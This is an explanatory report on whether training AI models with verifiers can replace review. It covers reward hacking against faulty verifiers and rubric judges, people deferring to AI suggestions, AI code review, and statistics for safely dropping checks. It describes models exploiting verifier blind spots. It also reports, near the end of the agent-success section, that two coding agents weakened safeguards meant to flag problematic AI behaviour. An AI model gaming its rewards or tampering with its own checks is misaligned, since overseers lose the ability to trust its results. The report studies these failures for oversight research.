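Faults that rejected right answers mostly just delayed learning. In the most extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then learned arithmetic.

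Faults that accepted wrong answers were worse. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave after only about 50 training steps. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. Another version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began opening its answers with that word but still reasoned mostly correctly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to the figures in Gupta and Joshi's review. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had begun writing Python-like code and making up the code's output.

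To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues use an exact verifier to compare answers that contain a trigger with the model's other answers. Suppose the model already uses the trigger often. If answers with the trigger are worse than average, rewarding it destroys the model's ability to do the task. If they are better than average, accuracy still rises, but not as far as it could. A rare trigger that goes with bad answers tends to disappear by itself.

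The initial error rate can't show which of these will happen. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models were worse, apparently because training now pushed their answers consistently in one direction.

Gupta and Joshi find much the same in verifiers whose errors were not introduced deliberately. Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, while language models used as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. The model being trained can sometimes exploit this second kind of error. In one experiment, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as a correct solution.

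Models can't exploit every natural fault, though. In another experiment, lax unit tests inflated the reward during training by more than eight points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems. The models had evidently not found a way to produce more of the wrong programs that the tests accepted. The model's ability to find and repeat a fault therefore matters more than whether a researcher introduced it or it arose naturally.

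### Wrong answers that the model already prefers

Some researchers had reported that models learned almost as much from answer keys that were entirely wrong as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one of these keys and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the correct answer.

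A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on an answer key containing only wrong answers scored about nine points lower than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. The loss was proportional to the share of wrong answers, at about 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong.

The wrong answers in this key were mistakes that the same Qwen model had made earlier, so it could reproduce them easily. Its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. After training, the model still solved slightly more problems than before when it had one attempt at each, but it solved fewer when it had several.

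Human labeling errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected these and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version. The models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. A method that adjusts for a known rate of random error did not reliably help, presumably because the errors weren't random.

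This seems to contradict Plesner and colleagues' findings, but their errors changed randomly on each pass, whereas a wrong entry in an answer key trains the model toward the same wrong answer every time.

### Majority votes as labels

The easiest labels to get come from the model being trained. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model answer each mathematics problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every response that matched it.

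At first this worked well. On two of three training sets, the model's best score on new problems was about the same as with real answers, and roughly double its starting score. A similar experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi helps explain why. At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the correct answer is 12, the most common answer is 15, and one response gives 20. The label is wrong, but the response still correctly gets a reward of zero. As long as the model's mistakes are scattered, most of them don't match the majority answer.

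Training a model to agree with itself makes its mistakes less scattered. On the third and largest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward for self-agreement rose sharply. The model had begun to write what looked like random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This maximizes the reward, much as accepting everything did for the models that suffered always-yes collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the right moment, so some real labels are still necessary, though far fewer.

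Some damage can occur before the collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe majority-vote training in which average accuracy held steady or rose, while the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for 0.7%. This can happen if a model becomes more consistent on problems it usually solves but stops solving those it used to solve only occasionally.

### Satisfying the rubric

The general problem predates RLVR. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, and showed that a language model can be trained too far towards a high score. As *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises the result, past a certain point further training keeps raising the score from the original reward model while the score from a more trusted one falls.

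Rubrics might help by dividing the judgement into specific questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which was weak at the task, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rescored the answers but had no part in the training.

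Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied. With the weak judge on medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of these at the start and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

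The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims the answer never made, or accepted answers that were only roughly on topic. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one therefore results in fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

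Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem without another judge. They have the model write an answer with the rubric in view, then compare how probable that answer is with and without the rubric. If training is working, the two probabilities should converge, because the model is learning to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, progress on this measure stopped within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, so anyone watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop training.

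Even the strong judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and almost one for factual accuracy. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

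The reference judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also relied on rubrics, so they might have approved of this model too.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to see when models would start exploiting them. According to Gupta and Joshi, models started exploiting six of the eight biases after between 68 and 478 steps and did not exploit the other two. A short trial run could easily end before the exploitation started.

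### Better answers and a weaker check

Noisy labels can therefore improve a model's average accuracy while making its remaining mistakes harder for the verifier to catch. Egashira and colleagues saw this when they tried to compensate for their faulty verifiers by using an exact one at every tenth step. This fixed most of the damage in the runs that had levelled off, but the models usually kept their tricks for getting past the faulty verifier and combined them with correct reasoning. By the end, their arithmetic was good, but the faulty verifier accepted almost every wrong answer they still gave.

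A verifier can also catch a smaller share of mistakes because the generator is better. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's mistakes but only 17% of a strong one's. The earlier filtering example assumed a very similar decline. The table applies these two rates to an imaginary model that improves from 60% to 90% accuracy, with a verifier that accepts every right answer.

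| Out of 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 900 |
| Wrong, and the verifier rejects them | 272 | 17 |
| Wrong, but the verifier accepts them | 128 | 83 |

This is a good result for a developer who only wants a better model. Although the labels were imperfect, the model gives 300 more right answers, and the errors the verifier misses only made the improvement smaller.

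For a developer who wants to remove the check, the blind spots matter much more. Of the 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, but the verifier now approves 983. Someone who used it as the final test would probably conclude that the model was 98% accurate and hardly needed reviewing. As in the filtering example, a different reviewer might still catch most of the wrong answers. The training verifier is the worst choice for this test because the model was trained to produce answers that verifier approves.

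*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a better procedure, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps. The paper tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects. If that share grows, the model is probably learning to satisfy the training judge more than to do the task.

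But a second judge can have the same blind spots. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge held out for evaluation. One of these models won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A developer would have to audit any judge on the trained model's own outputs before relying on it to show that review is unnecessary.

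## What review catches in practice

A review pass is worth doing only if it catches mistakes that the generator still makes. Catch rates are hard to measure in everyday work because nobody knows which mistakes the review missed. The best evidence comes from experiments where researchers already knew the right answers, and from the few organisations that have published what their checks find.

### People checking AI answers

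Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested people on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a model is lying. They paid 416 online workers for 35,613 judgements and used the most common answer among three workers as the human answer. They mostly chose material that a screening model had found difficult, so there were many errors to catch.

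Working alone, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. They often failed on different questions, and people were right on 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong.

Other workers answered the same questions with help from Sonnet, which suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7%, but they were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. The table converts these percentages into numbers of questions.

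| Out of 1,000 questions | People alone | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right, people right | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet right, people wrong | 155 | 107 |
| Sonnet wrong, people right | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet wrong, people wrong | 220 | 276 |

With Sonnet's help, people made fewer mistakes of their own but corrected 56 fewer of Sonnet's. Their accuracy barely changed, so tracking accuracy alone would not have shown that they had become much less useful as a check.

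A different kind of help, from Google's Gemini, had a similar effect. Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the share of Gemini's errors that workers corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so the workers were mostly reading its answers.

Shi and colleagues don't claim the assistance caused these declines. They recruited the groups separately and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also measured errors against the answers each model gave alone, which could differ from the suggestions workers saw. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting.

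Even so, some details suggest that people deferred to the models. Sonnet's list sometimes included both a correct answer and a wrong one that Sonnet preferred. Workers didn't know which one that was, and the order was random. Yet on a set of questions about lying, workers who picked from the list in such cases chose the correct answer only 11% of the time. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing.

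One possible remedy is to show people the evidence without the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which this led people to rely on AI more appropriately. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's. Rethlas, the proving system described earlier, similarly hides the generator's reasoning from its verifier.

People who work alone can be a valuable check even when they are no more accurate than the model. The correlation between human and model errors was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's. If someone could always tell whether to trust the person or Sonnet, accuracy would reach 78.0%. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and answer sources, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone.

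### Mistakes that look right

The online workers had no special training, but doctors also miss many AI errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The cases were simulated, and more experienced doctors might have caught more.

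The other experiment was a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. Physicians who saw AI recommendations containing errors were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group. They had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which was not enough to protect them from the errors.

Ashoo, a physician, divides checking a medical answer into three steps. The doctor confirms that the cited sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, then that the interpretation of them is correct, and finally that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. Looking up a citation is easy, but the later steps can require the doctor to work out the answer again. A busy reviewer is likely to check only the citations, and an answer can be wrong even when all of them are accurate.

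*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem in programming. Thirty-six people completed tasks with a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong without producing an error message. Participants who missed the silent defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed them, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what share of defects they catch.

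Training the generator could make this worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so checking can become more expensive as AI output improves. The paper also cites an economic analysis in which the pay needed to keep supervisors alert rises with the AI's accuracy. A better generator can also lead to more harm if people use it more. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half (3 × ½ = 1.5).

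### Code review at OpenAI

AI companies now use models to review most of their own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI runs on every change its engineers propose. The reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. In OpenAI's tests, this helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms than a reviewer that saw only the changed lines.

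The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Engineers change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. If each flagged Codex change had exactly one comment, review would lead to a correction in about 17% of all Codex changes.

The deployed reviewer still found useful corrections in Codex's code, even though OpenAI had already used stricter automated checks to train Codex to write code. The training checks were designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, while the deployed reviewer omits doubtful findings so that engineers don't start ignoring it. This makes the result some of the most relevant evidence on whether training can replace review.

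OpenAI's reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes the code. Lu and colleagues found that strong models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, but those models had no tools. OpenAI's reviewer can run the code and look at parts of the project that the change affects, so it can learn things the generator may not have known. Engineers' project guidelines and unstated intentions also vary more in real use than in training.

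None of these figures is a catch rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues did measure how many known bugs it could find with different amounts of computation. The reviewer found a large share of them using far less computation than was used to write the code. However, it consistently found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in code written by people, and its performance fell more on Codex's code when it had less computation. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that bugs in Codex's code may be harder to find, but the results would also fit a reviewer that fails to notice some of the same mistakes as the generator. All the bugs in this test came from an earlier model's review comments, which people had confirmed, so the test left out any bugs that both the earlier model and the engineers had missed.

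OpenAI reports fewer bug fixes after changes go into the codebase, and over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Code review at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel. The system then tries to confirm each bug before reporting it. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of its code changes that received substantial review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

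The system reported problems in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 problems per change, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. Small changes can still be dangerous. In one case, a single altered line would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem.

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, but the true rate is probably higher, since an engineer might ignore a doubtful finding without marking it. Some findings concern mistakes the generator didn't make. When an outside customer changed the encryption code in a storage product, the reviewer found an older bug nearby that kept erasing stored keys. Better training of the generator would not have prevented that bug.

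Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These bugs had already got past whatever checks were in place at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most.

Neither account states whether the models that wrote this code had trained on reviewed changes, so the figures don't directly measure how much review still adds after such training. The Decoder reports that Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026.

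By October 2026, Anthropic was trying to cut human review time to the least "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents", according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). A revert undoes a change that engineers had already accepted. The developer paddo (2026) summarises the process in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and runs the tests. Other Claude agents look for bugs and vote on what they find. A classifier then sets how many people must review the change, based on its risk, and the number can be zero.

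From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may not have fallen, however. If changes had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from review, because Anthropic's models were improving too.

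Extra rounds of review can waste effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a change that went through more than fifty rounds overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

Every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is a version of Claude, and paddo's records suggest this is a weakness. paddo had a different model review a change that Claude had already passed 51 times, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. The records cover only one developer's work, and paddo may have asked for another opinion mainly on risky changes. A fresh review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs. But the result agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that checks by a different model family help most.

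*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that review is a problem.

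### How often agents finish without help

Code review covers only work that an agent has submitted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead estimates how often its agents complete whole research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
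|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months, but they still completed fewer than half of those tasks without help. Some of the change may reflect which tasks OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate. They could have started giving agents easier work, or harder work as their trust grew.

In OpenAI's September report, according to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention. So a person watching the work often turned a likely failure into a success, which is the purpose of a review pass. The September figures left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the true success rate could be higher or lower.

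Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. A developer who used the overall average to decide how much checking to remove would check the monitoring too much or the coding too little.

Agents also must not be able to change the checks on their work. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent that can edit its own tests could similarly raise its pass rate without improving its work.

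### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid many of these problems by using a proof checker. Researchers released several of the major AI proofs of 2026 with computer-checkable versions written in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's kernel, which checks the steps, only applies fixed logical rules.

This check takes little compute because the proof already contains all the steps. Finding the proof may involve thousands of failed attempts, but the kernel has to check only the finished proof. The check is decisive because the kernel is unaffected by how convincing an argument sounds, which can mislead a doctor or a language model. The kernel's accuracy also doesn't fall when errors are rare, and nobody has to collect quality labels to estimate how many invalid proofs it accepts.

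People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof, because they can concentrate on the statement and its definitions.

Translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language has been the most laborious part of using proof checkers, and AI has reduced that work. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) cites a project that produced about 130,000 lines of formal mathematics from a topology textbook in roughly two weeks. Proof checkers are also useful for training. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from about 80 million formal statements, with Lean checking its attempts. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. There is still reason to keep the checker after training a model this way, since running it takes little computation and removes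 almost all doubt about whether a proof is valid.

Without a checker, a model may write a proof of something false. Koren cites BrokenMath, a test that gives models theorems altered to be false. The best model tested still produced a supposed proof about 29% of the time. A reader who sees only the finished text can't easily tell these from real proofs.

### The most finished-looking draft

Economic theory uses mathematics, but Koren notes that researchers don't yet routinely write its central concepts in formal languages. Koren therefore compared three other ways of checking AI work on one problem, designing incentives to discourage students and teachers from manipulating a university's grading system.

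In the simplest version, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a complete proof under strict instructions to justify every step and separate what it had proved from what it had conjectured, and nothing else checked the result. In another version, Claude proposed results and OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, while Koren sorted through the objections and ran numerical simulations. The most elaborate version followed the design of Zheng and colleagues' AI co-mathematician. It used separate agents for literature, proofs and code, and a reviewer had to approve each part.

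The single proof looked the most finished, though it had received the least checking. The multi-agent project looked the least finished because of its many notes about unproved claims, but those notes were more useful than polished prose for deciding what to trust.

Outside criticism also removed real errors. Together, Claude and Codex caught three of their own false claims, including one that the proposed payments would balance. In the multi-agent project, the reviewer rejected a scheme meant to reward honest grading. The scheme scored each grader using a number that didn't depend on what that grader had observed, so honesty could not improve the score.

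Self-checking did help somewhat. The model working alone correctly declined to claim that its payments would balance and warned that another argument depended on an assumption. But as Koren points out, a model can't flag a mistake it doesn't notice. Instructions to write carefully can also make a mistaken proof look more trustworthy.

Koren presents this as a single example run by one person and stresses that the mathematics in the paper remains unverified, so we know how many errors were caught but not how many remain. Two of the versions also contain the same unusual formula, although each was produced without access to the other. Koren takes this as a reason for more confidence in the formula, but Claude Opus 4.8 produced both versions, so they might share a mistake.

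### A trial of fewer second readings

Medical researchers have tested reduced checking far more rigorously. In standard breast cancer screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram, so the second reading acts as a review of the first. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI system that decided which mammograms needed both readings.

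The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read those the system rated as riskier. The system also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

| Result | Standard double reading | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
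| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. These cancers show what the check missed. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI system met the standard, but the result does not show that it reduced interval cancers. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

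The trial doesn't show what would have happened if hospitals had simply dropped the second reading. The AI system removed some readings and improved others, so its help in finding cancers may have outweighed any harm from the missing readings. Finding more cancers is not always better, because some would never have caused illness. But the increase was in invasive cancers, with no consistent increase in cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

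Follow-up made the comparison possible. A cancer that both the AI system and the radiologists missed could still be diagnosed later, when the woman developed symptoms. These diagnoses gave the researchers quality labels for mammograms that had passed the check, without relying on the AI system's judgement. The labels were slow to arrive and rare. The last women joined in December 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026. The published rates imply only about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, out of roughly 53,000 women in each.

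Software teams get similar information from reverts and incidents, usually much sooner. But a bug that nobody notices leads to neither. Anthropic's published figures also compare different months instead of randomly assigned groups. For a research plan or a legal memo, there may be no later event that exposes a mistake.

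## How to show that a check can be dropped

Before the mammography trial began, its researchers decided how large an increase in missed cancers they had to rule out. A developer who wants to drop a check on AI output needs a similar standard, based on the cost of the check and the cost of an uncaught error. Manufacturers have long used a rule based on these costs to decide whether to inspect suppliers' parts.

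### When a check pays for itself

The rule comes from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it. Suppose that a share *p* of parts are defective, that inspecting a part costs *k*, and that a defective part costs *c* to put right later. Inspection costs *k* per part, and skipping it costs *pc* on average. The cheapest policy is to inspect every part if

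p > k/c

and none if *p* is lower. In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer tested every circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. A faulty circuit cost $30 to repair, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% were faulty. The actual rate was 0.015%, and the tests wasted nearly $18 per television. In another, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500. Its threshold was 0.05% and its error rate was 0.1%, so it saved money by checking everything.

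Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect. If a checker catches only a share *s* of errors, it prevents an average loss of *psc* per output, so it pays for itself only if

p > k/(sc).

Suppose a check costs $2 and an error that gets through costs $500. Dropping the check saves money when the error rate is below a threshold, which is 0.4% if the checker catches every error and 1.6% if it catches a quarter of them. For reviewers like the junior clinicians who found about 16% of false statements, the threshold would be 2.5%. False alarms also raise it. If the checker that catches every error wrongly flagged 1% of good outputs, and each false alarm wasted $50, its threshold would rise from 0.4% to about 0.5%.

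Training changes both the error rate *p* and the catch rate *s*. Suppose it reduces a model's error rate from 5% to 1%, and the checker's catch rate falls from 68% to 17%, as in the test that Gupta and Joshi cite. The check used to save $17 per output and now saves $0.85, which is less than its $2 cost, so the developer should drop it. But a different $2 check that still caught 68% of the errors would save $3.40 per output. The rule can therefore show that a particular check is no longer worth its cost, but not that review in general is unnecessary.

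Checking also takes more effort for some tasks than for others. *The Checking Problem* (2026) points out that checking data extracted from a document takes much less effort than extracting it, while checking a judgement can take nearly as much as making it.

Reviewers can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which an error takes κ minutes to find on average. If an error costs R minutes to repair when found and *c* minutes when missed, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of

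p* = κ/(c − R),

and the best time to spend is κ ln(p/p*). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. A draft from a model that is wrong 10% of the time deserves about 12 minutes, and one from a model that is wrong 2% of the time deserves about four. In this model, the share of drafts that still contain an error after checking is 0.85% in both cases. Better drafts save checking time, but they don't make the final work more accurate until the error rate falls below the threshold.

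This works only if the reviewer has a good estimate of the error rate. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When told the drafting model's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told a rate ten times lower, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used only one reviewer model, but it shows how an optimistic estimate can weaken a check even when nobody has formally removed it.

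### How many clean outputs are enough

If a model's error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. So if an audit of *n* outputs finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

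To show that the error rate is below 0.4%, a developer needs about 750 clean outputs, assuming the auditor finds every error. If the auditor misses half of them, a true error rate of 0.4% would appear as 0.2%, so the developer would need about 1,500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, likewise advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report that it found none.

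A good model can easily fail such an audit. If its true error rate is 0.2%, half the threshold, it has only a 22% chance of producing 750 correct outputs in a row. The developer can instead plan a larger audit that allows one error in about 1,190 outputs, or two in about 1,570. It has to choose the size beforehand, because extending the audit after each disappointing result makes a false pass more likely.

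The audit also has to be worth its cost. Suppose that a careful audit costs $20 per output, so 750 outputs cost $15,000. If the true error rate is 0.2%, dropping a perfect $2 check saves $2 per output and adds $1 in expected losses, so the developer would recover the cost of the audit after 15,000 outputs. For a smaller job, it would be cheaper to keep checking.

The developer can test an existing check more simply. The condition p > k/(sc) is the same as ps > k/c, where *ps* is the share of outputs in which the check catches a real error. The developer can measure *ps* by running the check as usual and confirming whether each error it flags is real. If the check catches no real errors in 750 outputs, it is probably not worth $2 per output, whatever its catch rate. The developer would still need a better reviewer to find out how many errors remain.

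### Costly errors and changing tasks

An estimated average cost of $500 per error can miss rare errors that cost far more. If 99% of errors cost $500 and 1% cost $50,000, the average is $995, which halves the threshold to 0.2% and doubles the audit to about 1,500 outputs. It is also hard to learn how common the $50,000 errors are. To show that they alone cost less than $2 per output on average, the developer would have to show that they occur in fewer than 0.004% of outputs, which would take about 75,000 outputs with no such error.

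The audit applies only to the mix of tasks it sampled. Suppose a model gets 0.1% of routine tasks wrong and 3% of unusual ones. If 10% of tasks are unusual, the overall error rate is 0.39%, just below the 0.4% threshold. If users come to trust the model and the share of unusual tasks rises to 15%, the error rate becomes 0.54%, although the model hasn't changed. Showing that five kinds of task each meet the threshold would take five audits, or about 3,750 clean outputs in total.

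Similar tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. Treating every task as independent produced a false difference between systems 18.8% of the time. Accounting for each task's project reduced this to 3.5%. Similarly, 750 outputs for ten customers may provide little evidence about how the system would perform for an eleventh.

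Developers also tend to look at the results while an audit is still running. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, recalculated after every output, contained the true success rate at every look in only 53.5% of runs. A *confidence sequence*, which is designed for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%. Its intervals are wider, and its coverage guarantee holds only if the model stays the same and the tasks keep coming from the same source.

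### Using an AI judge to audit more outputs

Each audited output needs a reliable quality label, and those are scarce, so a developer might have people label a small sample and use an AI judge for the rest. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to adjust for the judge's mistakes. If the judge flags a share *d* of bad outputs and a share *f* of good ones, a true error rate of α produces a flagged share of

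f + (d − f)α.

The developer uses this as the threshold, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the judge and for chance in the sample.

This works much better when error rates are high. Suppose the judge flags 80% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones. It would then flag 5.3% of outputs from a model with a 0.4% error rate, and 5.0% from a perfect model. To tell the two apart, the developer would need to know the judge's false-alarm rate to within a fraction of that 0.3-point difference. Even with 1,000 good outputs labelled by people, the standard error of that rate would be about 0.7 points. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a tolerated failure rate of 25%, where this uncertainty matters less.

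The judge's accuracy can also change with the work it assesses. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that assessed agents' work on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but a correction based on short runs would be wrong for an agent that works for longer. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend having people audit a random selection of runs from each agent. In their simulation, correcting every agent's score with the same two judge error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points, while random human audits reduced the bias to less than 0.3 points.

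### When a better model makes its checker look worse

A developer also needs to know whether the checker still works, and testing it on the model's latest outputs can be badly misleading. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) consider outputs that must meet two requirements, F and M. A checker scores only F, but the developer tests it against overall success. The test measures how often the checker scores a random successful output higher than a random failed one, with ties counting as half. A result of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

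Let *q* be the share of failed outputs that meet F and fail only M. The test result is

(1 − q)A_own + qA_cross,

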